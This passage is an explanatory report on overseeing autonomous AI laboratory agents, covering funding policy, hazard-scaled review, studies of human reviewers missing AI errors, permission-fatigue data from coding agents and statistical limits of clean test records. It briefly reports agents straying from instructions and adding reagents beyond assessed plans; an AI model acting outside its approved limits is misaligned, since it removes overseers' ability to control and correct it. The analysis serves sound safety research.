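The order does not require a person to approve experiments, and it does not create a system for reporting accidents. The Secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships, but the required topics do not include safety incidents. Existing laws still apply, so the order adds little to current protections rather than removing them.

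In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note that the order came while the government was still rewriting its rules on dangerous biological research. They see the programme as a good opportunity to finish that work. They also warn that federal rules clearly cover federally funded research but may not cover a private laboratory that uses federal models or data in its own experiments.

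The funding encourages autonomy. In slides for applicants, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) says proposals must show an "AI Advantage" and lists autonomous experimental campaigns as one way to do so. In October 2026, the Department of Energy released a free, optional package of guidance that covers AI safety and how to evaluate and monitor agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

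### Britain and the EU

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), which directs up to £137 million to AI in science, also includes a call for proposals to build or expand autonomous laboratories. But in the same plan, the government promised to develop a framework for safe deployment with the teams that build AI systems for the whole research process. The framework is meant to cover risks in particular fields, such as biological security.

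The EU is spending €108 million on the pilot phase of RAISE, a virtual institute that will pool computing power, data and researchers. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) promises training and tools for "ethics by design", in which researchers deal with ethical problems from the start. This approach relies on guidance more than regulation, and the EU's AI Act already exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

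The Commission also cites a survey in which 63% of researchers were concerned about a lack of guidelines, which the Commission says hinders the adoption of AI. The survey suggests that too few rules, as well as too many, can slow science, because a university that doesn't know what it is allowed to do may decide not to go ahead. But a survey of opinions can't show how much research this uncertainty has delayed.

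### How long review takes

Supporters of lighter requirements need to know how much time review takes and how much harm it prevents to show that heavy requirements do more harm than good. Complaints about bureaucracy don't answer either question. In February 2026, more than 400 people from universities, research charities and other organisations met to discuss the Genesis Mission. According to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), participants called red tape a major challenge and thought universities could be "much too cautious".

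However, the participants were complaining about contracts, intellectual property and data sharing, and they gave no figures. Dropping safety reviews would not speed up contract negotiations. The participants asked for standard agreements and a central system for compliance, which would save time without changing who approves an experiment.

The few figures from working systems are fairly encouraging for human review. Automation at the Berkeley accelerator still saved hours of preparation when human approval was required, and a single approval in the Toronto dye campaign covered hours of unattended work. Neither case included a measurement of how much faster the work would have gone without approval. Burugupalli and colleagues' planned trial of VITAL should provide some figures on validation.

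### Scaling requirements to the hazard

Most people who want lighter requirements would keep strict ones for dangerous work. They usually propose scaling the requirements to the hazard, much as the FDA's draft guidance does for AI in drug decisions. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend something similar for laboratories, with several tiers of safety measures and clear rules on when people must supervise.

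A laboratory could grade each campaign by asking how bad the worst plausible accident would be, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether it could spread beyond the room. Low-hazard work would need only ordinary safety rules and a log. The laboratory would add enforced limits, approval of plans and formal validation as the hazard increased.

**Optimising a dye.** In the Toronto campaign, the agent could waste samples or rank the oxidants wrongly, but it was unlikely to hurt anyone. Ordinary chemical-safety rules, restricted permissions and a log seem sufficient. The grade would apply only to the quantities used in the campaign. An oxidant that is safe in a tiny well could start a fire when used by the litre, so anyone who scaled up the best recipe would need a new assessment.

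**Culturing a pathogen.** BacterAI finds the limits of microbial growth, which helps researchers choose conditions in which a harmless industrial microbe will thrive. The same software and robots could find the best conditions for growing a pathogen. Using small volumes would do little to make this work safe, and it would need review by a biosafety committee, secure containment and strict limits on what the agent could try. Delay can do harm here too, since researchers may need to grow a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it.

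An AI agent that chose a patient's doses by itself would need thorough validation, because a single error could kill the patient. But requiring a doctor to approve every dose could also be dangerous if the patient needed one quickly. Automated insulin pumps avoid this delay. Regulators assess the device in advance, and it then adjusts the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval. A similar agent would need extensive testing beforehand, a maximum dose it couldn't change, and a doctor supervising the treatment as a whole.

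In the patient's case, the greatest hazard doesn't require the most approvals, so a scale that only added more human checks at each level would set the wrong requirements.

### When the agent chooses the next experiment

These cases are fairly easy to grade because somebody has named the dye, organism or drug in advance. The main objection to scaled requirements is that an agent may choose an experiment that nobody graded. AutoDNA's extra cobalt salt and GPT-5's added reagents caused no harm, but an assessment of the first plan would not have covered either.

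Grading every possible experiment isn't practical. Twenty chemicals can make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting variations in the amounts, the temperature or the order of mixing.

The laboratory could instead grade the worst experiment possible with the materials, quantities and equipment it permits. The agent could then choose experiments freely within those limits, but would have to stop for a new assessment before going beyond them.

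The drawback is that many ordinary laboratories would get a high grade. If the shelves hold both a strong oxidiser and a flammable solvent, the worst case is a fire, even if the agent never plans to combine them. To qualify for lighter requirements and reduce its paperwork, the laboratory would have to remove one of them or install controls that prevent the agent from mixing them.

This works best when people already understand the materials. A chemist who wants an agent to discover new reactions can't say what the worst reaction would be, so the laboratory would have little basis for giving that work a low grade.

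## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

All four positions rely partly on human judgement. Even a laboratory that uses fixed limits needs a person to set them and decide when the agent may go further. The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often reviewers notice mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors AI advice that contains known errors and see who follows it.

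### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, while the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed advice did significantly worse.

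So the course didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. But because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, part of the gap may reflect how much the good advice helped.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions every time, but the doctors could see them only in some consultations. The consultations with hidden suggestions show how often doctors would have made the assistant's mistake anyway, which helps separate those cases from ones where the assistant misled them.

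When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in about 56% of consultations with its suggestions visible and 39% with them hidden, though the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and one of the study's authors works for the company that makes that model.

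The 39% matters for laboratories because a reviewer is unlikely to catch an error they would have made themselves. Reviewers will miss such errors most often in new areas of research, where nobody has much experience.

An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better when it was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

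GPT-4o is well behind current models, and Dratsch and colleagues used no real AI. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people won't necessarily catch more of the ones that remain. A long run of good advice may make reviewers less careful, which is the effect that the first ten mammograms in the Dratsch study were meant to have.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested a setting closer to a loop of experiments. An AI system wrongly told physicians that some fictitious patients were highly sensitive to a treatment and others were not. The physicians then treated a series of patients and saw results showing that all were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this. A scientist who sees an agent's results after every round could have the same difficulty if the agent's explanation is wrong.

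People can also trust AI too little. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. After the tool gave some unsuitable responses, clinicians lost confidence in it and ignored many of its useful recommendations. A laboratory reviewer who reacted the same way might reject good experiments or stop reading the agent's warnings.

### People with AI against the better of the two

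The largest review of this question found less discouraging results for people than these trials did, but its results for teamwork aren't very encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that researchers can compare experiments with different scoring systems.

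People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as they do when approving or rejecting a plan. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination may have had a small advantage, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

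Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
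|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A chemist reviewing a familiar reaction may therefore judge the agent's work well, like the people who identified birds. The same chemist could be worse at judging an unfamiliar recipe for cell extract, like the people who read hotel reviews.

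All these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before current models. If the pattern still holds, human review should become less useful as agents overtake people at more tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that fits this pattern. Physicians who used a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who did not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

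However, these results don't show that an approval gate makes a laboratory more dangerous. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only refuse a plan can't do that. A mistaken refusal usually does no more harm than wasting time, so a reviewer who catches even a few dangerous plans makes the laboratory safer than it would be with the agent alone. That advantage disappears if the operator removes another safeguard because a person is now checking.

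The experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant completed about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.3), although the estimate was uncertain. When they got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

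This result is encouraging for laboratories, which can tell reviewers what happened to the experiments they approved. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference.

### What users of coding agents approve

Programmers who use AI agents may approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

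According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that users miss errors, because most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

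An automated checker called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, 89.6% would have been stopped, so the testers would have added only 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, which gives it an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so mistakes mattered less to them. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

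Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a change of mind or a difference in taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors people catch. But the gap gives some support to reviewing whole plans rather than single steps.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

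Waiting to see what an agent does before intervening suits software better than laboratories, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. In a separate sample of actions by customers' own agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. A laboratory supervisor who waits may intervene too late to prevent lasting damage.

The sample provides little evidence about laboratory work in general. Nearly half of the actions involved software engineering. One group of requests concerned moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, but Anthropic acknowledges that actions in its data may have been simulated. It also had data from only one provider and used Claude to classify the actions.

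None of these studies tested people who review AI-written laboratory protocols. Such reviewers might do much better than the coding testers, since they can take longer over each decision and may work beside the equipment. But they might do worse at spotting hazards that are less obvious on the screen than a command that deletes a database. For example, the danger of adding 5 millilitres of acid depends on what is already in the flask.

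### Reviewing 36,000 experiments

OpenAI and Ginkgo's campaign tested more than 36,000 mixtures. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, and a minute is too short to think properly about an unfamiliar mixture.

Supporters of human approval can reply that people review designs and batches, not single reactions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends using an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility to set the points where a person must decide. Between those points, people could monitor the work, review it in batches or use AI to help them. Operators could relax the approval requirements once an agent had shown it was reliable.

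Reviewing the overall design of each round, rather than every plate, makes the work manageable. The campaign's six main rounds used 480 plates, so spending ten minutes on each plate would take 80 hours. Spending an hour on each round's design would take six hours.

But a reviewer sees less detail this way. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a plate of 78 different mixtures has less than eight seconds for each. That may be enough to notice an unsuitable ingredient or an odd range of concentrations, but they could easily miss a single wrong volume. Software is much better suited to checking every well, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the experiment makes sense.

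Even a good reviewer will miss some dangerous plans if there are enough plans to review. The following illustration uses invented numbers, except for the 13.6% catch rate from the coding study. Suppose agents write 36,000 separate plans and one in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 36 dangerous plans:

| Share of dangerous plans that the reviewer catches | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 5 | 31 |
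| 70% | 25 | 11 |
| 95% | 34 | 2 |

A second reviewer who also caught 70% could reduce the 11 to about three, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. They would probably miss many of the same plans, because some hazards are harder to see than others.

False alarms add to the problem. If the reviewer who catches 70% of dangerous plans also rejects 3% of safe ones, they would mistakenly reject about 1,080 plans, more than 40 for each dangerous plan they stop. Colleagues would soon complain, and the reviewer might start approving plans they have doubts about.

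### Ways to make review work

Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that operators validate human review. An operator could do this by planting errors in the agent's plans and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would need about 80 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. The software would also have to block the plans containing those errors, even if a reviewer approved them. Anthropic avoided the risk of running a planted error by changing only the text that testers saw, not the command itself.

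It is less clear whether planted errors make people better at reviewing. They provide immediate feedback, and Berger and colleagues found that the more successful studies combined such feedback with explanations. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments also had feedback and still struggled to learn that the AI was wrong.

Testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions but 5% later, which suggests that people should make far fewer than 50 decisions in one sitting. Even a limit of 20 would mean 24 sessions for the campaign's 480 plates. A lighter workload won't be enough if reviewers aren't looking for the right things, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

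Tobias and Wahab want reviewers to get plain-language summaries of the agent's plan, but the evidence on AI explanations is mostly disappointing. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

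These findings are about explanations of why an AI system gave a particular answer. A summary of what the robots are about to do is different, because a reviewer can compare it with the original request. The summary should also make the plan easier to verify, so it seems worth trying, but it needs to be tested separately.

Warnings about particular doubtful cases have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. The researchers told one group how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and showed them an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.

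The group with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few results here from a fairly recent model. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it could show green for an error that all three missed.

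**Giving reviewers authority to stop the work.** *From model failure to system harm* lists authority to decide among the things a clinician needs for meaningful oversight. This is hard to dispute, but it is an argument rather than a measured effect. The physicians in the trials were free to reject the AI's advice and still followed some that was wrong, so authority alone isn't enough. Laboratory reviewers may find it harder to use their authority, since refusing a plan leaves expensive robots idle. An operator could check whether managers overrule refusals, or whether reviewers who often refuse plans lose the job.

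Reviewers also need to keep the skills that make their judgement useful. Hosseini and colleagues raise this concern about trainees. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026), an opinion article in *Digital Discovery*, extends it to experienced researchers, who may lose skills they no longer practise. The article starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people to handle rare failures while taking away the practice they need to handle them well.

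da Silva and colleagues therefore want scientists to stay involved in the work. They favour tools that let chemists check whether a proposed molecule can actually be made. They would also have researchers register their models, training data and validation plans in advance for high-stakes work, journals use checklists for AI-based research, and funders require applicants to explain how human oversight fits into an experiment. The article has no new data on whether these measures work. Registration and checklists would mostly help people assess the research as a whole, so they wouldn't do much for someone who has to approve a plan that afternoon. Regular manual experiments might be a better way to keep that person's skills up to date.

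### A trial in working laboratories

A randomised trial could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would recruit scientists who already run a particular kind of experiment and give them AI-written protocols to review. Some would contain planted errors, such as a wrong unit, a missing control or two chemicals that react violently. No robot would carry out the protocols, so nobody would be at risk.

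The researchers would compare a checking program alone, a person alone, and a person who reviews what the program has passed. They could give another group of reviewers summaries and warning flags. Comparing the program alone with the program and a person together would be most useful, because it would show how many extra errors the person catches. The researchers should also count the safe protocols each arrangement rejects and time the reviews.

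A trial would need about 120 planted errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 85%, and more if some reviewers were much better than others. If one protocol in 20 contained an error, each group would have to review 2,400 protocols. At ten minutes per protocol, that would take each group 400 hours, or ten hours for each of 40 scientists. This is a lot of time, but less than the 600 hours needed to glance at every mixture in the GPT-5 campaign.

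Dangerous plans are probably much rarer than one in 20 in real laboratories, and people may stay more alert when they find errors regularly. The researchers could check this by planting errors in one protocol in ten for some reviewers and one in 100 for others. If the second group caught a much smaller share of the errors, the main trial would have made human review look better than it is.

If the reviewers stopped many of the dangerous protocols that the program missed, the case for requiring human approval in that kind of work would be strong. If they caught only about 5% of them, as the coding testers did, the operator would do better to spend most of the review hours testing the agent and setting its limits.

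## How much testing would justify leaving an agent unattended

An operator who can't rely on reviewers to catch an agent's errors needs evidence that errors will be rare, usually a good test record. A laboratory might supervise its agent for a few weeks, see nothing go wrong, and then let it run unattended overnight. That may be sensible, but only if the tests resembled the overnight work and there were enough of them.

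### Tests of laboratory agents

A model's knowledge is the easiest thing to test. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions that follow the protocols of the US workplace-safety regulator, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model has to spot hidden dangers and respond to high-stakes situations. None of the 19 models tested was flawless, and the models adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Extra training made smaller models much better, but other advanced techniques helped surprisingly little. *LabSafety Bench* advises researchers to choose a high-scoring model and still have people oversee it.

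Those 19 models are now well behind the best ones, so an operator can't use their scores to estimate how many hazards a current model would miss. The operator could test its own model on the same questions, but a newer model may have been trained on them.

A harder test is to have the model operate an instrument. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, describes an agent system that runs such a microscope, and a set of tasks covering the work from designing an experiment to analysing the results. The leading models of the time struggled even with basic tasks. Some that excelled at materials science questions did badly in the laboratory. Agents also strayed from their instructions, which the study calls "sleepwalking", and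 small changes in the wording or format of a request affected their performance.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about where such agents go wrong. The agents, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turn plain-language requests into instructions for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. The team wrote five requests of increasing difficulty, from preparing eight calibration samples to running a timed synthesis that moves vials between plates. They also wrote a correct procedure for each, to compare with the agents' versions.

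The study tested 20 configurations, which differed in the model, the number of agents, the access to calculation tools and how the system checked its own work. Each configuration attempted each of the five requests ten times, for a total of 1,000 attempts.

One score measured whether the agent had chosen the right steps. Precision is the share of the agent's steps that belong in the procedure, and recall is the share of the necessary steps that the agent included. The F1 score combines them:

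F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct procedure for the calibration samples has six steps. An agent that wrote all six and added two unnecessary ones would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.86. The best configuration's F1 score averaged about 0.87 over the five requests.

The other score measured errors in the amount of each chemical. In the best configuration, the typical error was about 3% of the difference between the largest and smallest correct amounts. The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, cut this error by 75% in single-agent systems and 83% in multi-agent ones.

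The second request asked for small amounts of an additive that the robot would dispense as a 1% solution. A vial that needs 1 microlitre of the additive should therefore get 100 microlitres of the solution. GPT-4o, the weaker model, treated the solution as pure additive. An agent that makes this mistake adds 1 microlitre of solution, so the vial gets a hundredth of the intended dose.

The researchers also automated the conversations, answering every question from an agent with "Please use your best judgment and proceed". This made the test harder than normal use. Some of the omissions are worrying. Agents left out the final step of cooling the plate to 25 °C about half the time when the request didn't mention it, but rarely when it did. A more complete request would solve this, but whoever writes it has to know that the step is necessary.

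Almost all of this testing took place on a computer. The team ran procedures for all five requests in the robot's simulation mode, in which the arms don't move, and ran only the two easiest on the robot itself. Panapitiya and colleagues report that both worked. R&D World reported that the robot was able to execute two of the five, but the paper doesn't report failures on the other three. AutoLabs therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well agents write procedures, but very little about what happens when they run experiments unattended.

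### Why good answers aren't enough

A model could answer every exam question about a chemical correctly and still get an experiment with it wrong. An exam question usually supplies the relevant facts and asks for one judgement, but an agent in the lab has to find the facts, turn them into exact amounts and give those amounts to a machine in the right form. In one AutoLabs test, the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" into a tool that calculated the strength of a solution, so it used the wrong strength in the rest of its calculations.

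Long jobs cause problems that short tests don't reveal. Panapitiya told R&D World that a model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation gets longer, so the team divided the work among several agents, each starting from its own instructions. An operator who plans to leave an agent alone for eight hours should test it for at least that long.

Small error rates also add up. AutoDNA's data-storage run took 9,365 steps. If each step had a 99.99% chance of success and no error could be corrected, the run would succeed only about 39% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their errors, as AutoDNA's did when it found the missing reagent transfer, so this calculation underestimates their chance of success. But it shows why a long experiment needs much higher reliability than a 99% exam score demonstrates.

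Zhu and Cai describe a related problem in tests of customer-service agents. Agents that sometimes completed a task were much less likely to complete it on every attempt. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

They also warn against misreading the time horizon, a popular measure of progress developed by Kwa and colleagues. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with an eight-hour horizon would fail at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, so it would be a mistake to conclude that someone can safely leave it alone for a working day.

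### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 300 realistic runs without a failure. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each run, and assume that the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 4.9%. It would be even lower if the failure rate were higher. Statisticians therefore say that 300 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. To get the bound for any number of runs, set the expression above equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is close to:

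*p* = 3 / *n*

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, and could even be zero, but the record can't establish that. For a campaign of 36,000 experiments, about the size of the GPT-5 campaign, the bounds look like this:

| Clean runs so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound allows in 36,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 360 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 |
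| 36,000 | 0.008% | 3 |
| 108,000 | 0.003% | 1 |

To be reasonably confident of no more than one failure on average, the operator would first need 108,000 clean runs, equal to three earlier campaigns of the same size. An average of one failure still means a 63% chance that at least one occurs. Reducing that chance to 5% would take more than two million clean runs.

Many experiments do not require a bound that tight. Wasting 360 wells in 36,000 would be a minor expense, but even one fire would be unacceptable. The operator should define the kinds of failure before testing and count each separately, because an agent that has wasted a few dozen wells may have caused no fires.

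A record with some failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. In the GPT-5 campaign, two flawed plates out of 480 got through, a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could have been as high as 1.3%.

All of these figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If people or instruments notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound after *n* apparently clean runs is about 3/(*d* × *n*). If the supervisor were no better than the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs would be 7% instead of 1%. About 41 runs would give the same bound if every failure were noticed. AutoLabs had a similar problem on a small scale. An expert systems engineer worked with the agents to get the best possible procedures, but still missed omitted stirring commands and caps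 assigned to the wrong plate.

A plate with 300 good wells is closer to one independent run than to 300, because a contaminated bottle can spoil every well on the plate. Tests spread over different days, bottles and operators are more informative, even if there are fewer of them.

### When the count has to start again

The calculation assumes that future runs will resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for a machine that fills identical vials, but less so for a research agent, whose job is to try new things.

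AutoLabs shows that success on easy runs can be misleading. All 20 configurations wrote a successful procedure for the calibration samples. But on the fourth request, which involved two sets of vials and several acids and alcohols, the simplest GPT-4o system got the amounts wrong by an average of 25% of their range. A laboratory that had tested this system only on calibration samples, even a thousand of them, would have had no warning of these errors.

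In a closed loop, the agent may also drift a little further from its tested conditions each round without anyone deciding that it should. The operator can compare each new plan with those conditions and treat a large difference as a reason to resume supervision.

Results from earlier runs also don't carry over to a new model, even if it is better overall. In the multi-agent version of AutoLabs, using o3-mini for every agent gave more accurate amounts than using it for just one. But the average F1 score was lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.86, mostly because the agents split the addition of water into unnecessary steps. Those steps were harmless, but the next upgrade might introduce a harmful change that the old model's record would not reveal.

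Frequent updates therefore limit how much a laboratory can prove this way. If it runs 1,000 experiments a month and changes the model every month, it cannot get the bound below 0.3% for the model it is using. Keeping a model for a year would bring the bound down to 0.025%, but the laboratory would go without a year of improvements. It might upgrade the agent that reads the literature and keep the one that controls the furnace unchanged.

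### Hundreds of successful operations

*Safe-SDL* proposes a rule for when an agent should get more freedom. At Level 2, the agent runs experiments while a person watches continuously. After enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", it can move to Level 3, where it works alone within operating limits and a person is on standby. An incident or a broken limit sends it back automatically, and it can advance again only after people have found the cause and checked the correction.

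After 300 operations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 900, it could still be 0.33%, or 120 failures in 36,000 runs. That would be far too little evidence for dangerous work if the agent's record were the only safeguard. But Level 3 also has enforced limits, so many of those failures would be blocked commands or ruined samples. Hundreds of operations may be enough for Level 3 if the limits are dependable, but they aren't enough for Level 4, where people check on the agent only periodically.

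The rule also needs a strict definition of success. If a supervisor at Level 2 grabs a tipping flask, the run should count as a failure, because the agent would have caused an accident if it had been alone.

Near misses like this are valuable because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. *Safe-SDL* encourages laboratories to report them and share the data. It lists overheating, robot collisions, mistaken materials and lapses in biological containment among the incidents that self-driving laboratories have already had, but it doesn't give the number of operations in the same period. Laboratories that pool their reports should include uneventful runs as well, so that an incident rate can be calculated.

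### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a step-by-step approach with patients. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends certain rules for 12 months. The company must report monthly how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. Either side can end the arrangement at any time, and patients who are harmed keep their existing legal remedies.

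The system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment is still working. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes three phases:

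1. A doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system issues renewals, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
3. The system issues renewals, and doctors check a random sample.

The letter requires "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can start, but doesn't specify a number of renewals. Other accounts give 250, but they differ on whether that means patients or prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published by *JAMA Health Forum*, says doctors will review the output for the first 250 patients. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-services company, gives the same figure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* say doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

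Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class would give much better evidence than reviewing 250 in total. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Even if all 250 renewals were correct, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.2%, and the review might miss a serious problem with one drug. If 250 renewals in each class were all correct, the same 1.2% bound would apply to each class separately. This matters because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may be poor at judging antidepressants.

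The accounts also differ on the second phase. Healthesystems reports that doctors will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, which would bring the bound down to about 0.24% if all 1,250 decisions were free of errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Sampling requires less review but finds rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 500 were wrong and doctors checked 100 a month, they would take five months on average to find the first mistake.

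In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare gives the main figures:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
| First doctor agreed with the renewal | 91% of those |
| First or second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 97% of those |
| System passed the case to a doctor instead | 28% of cases |
| Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 69% of those |

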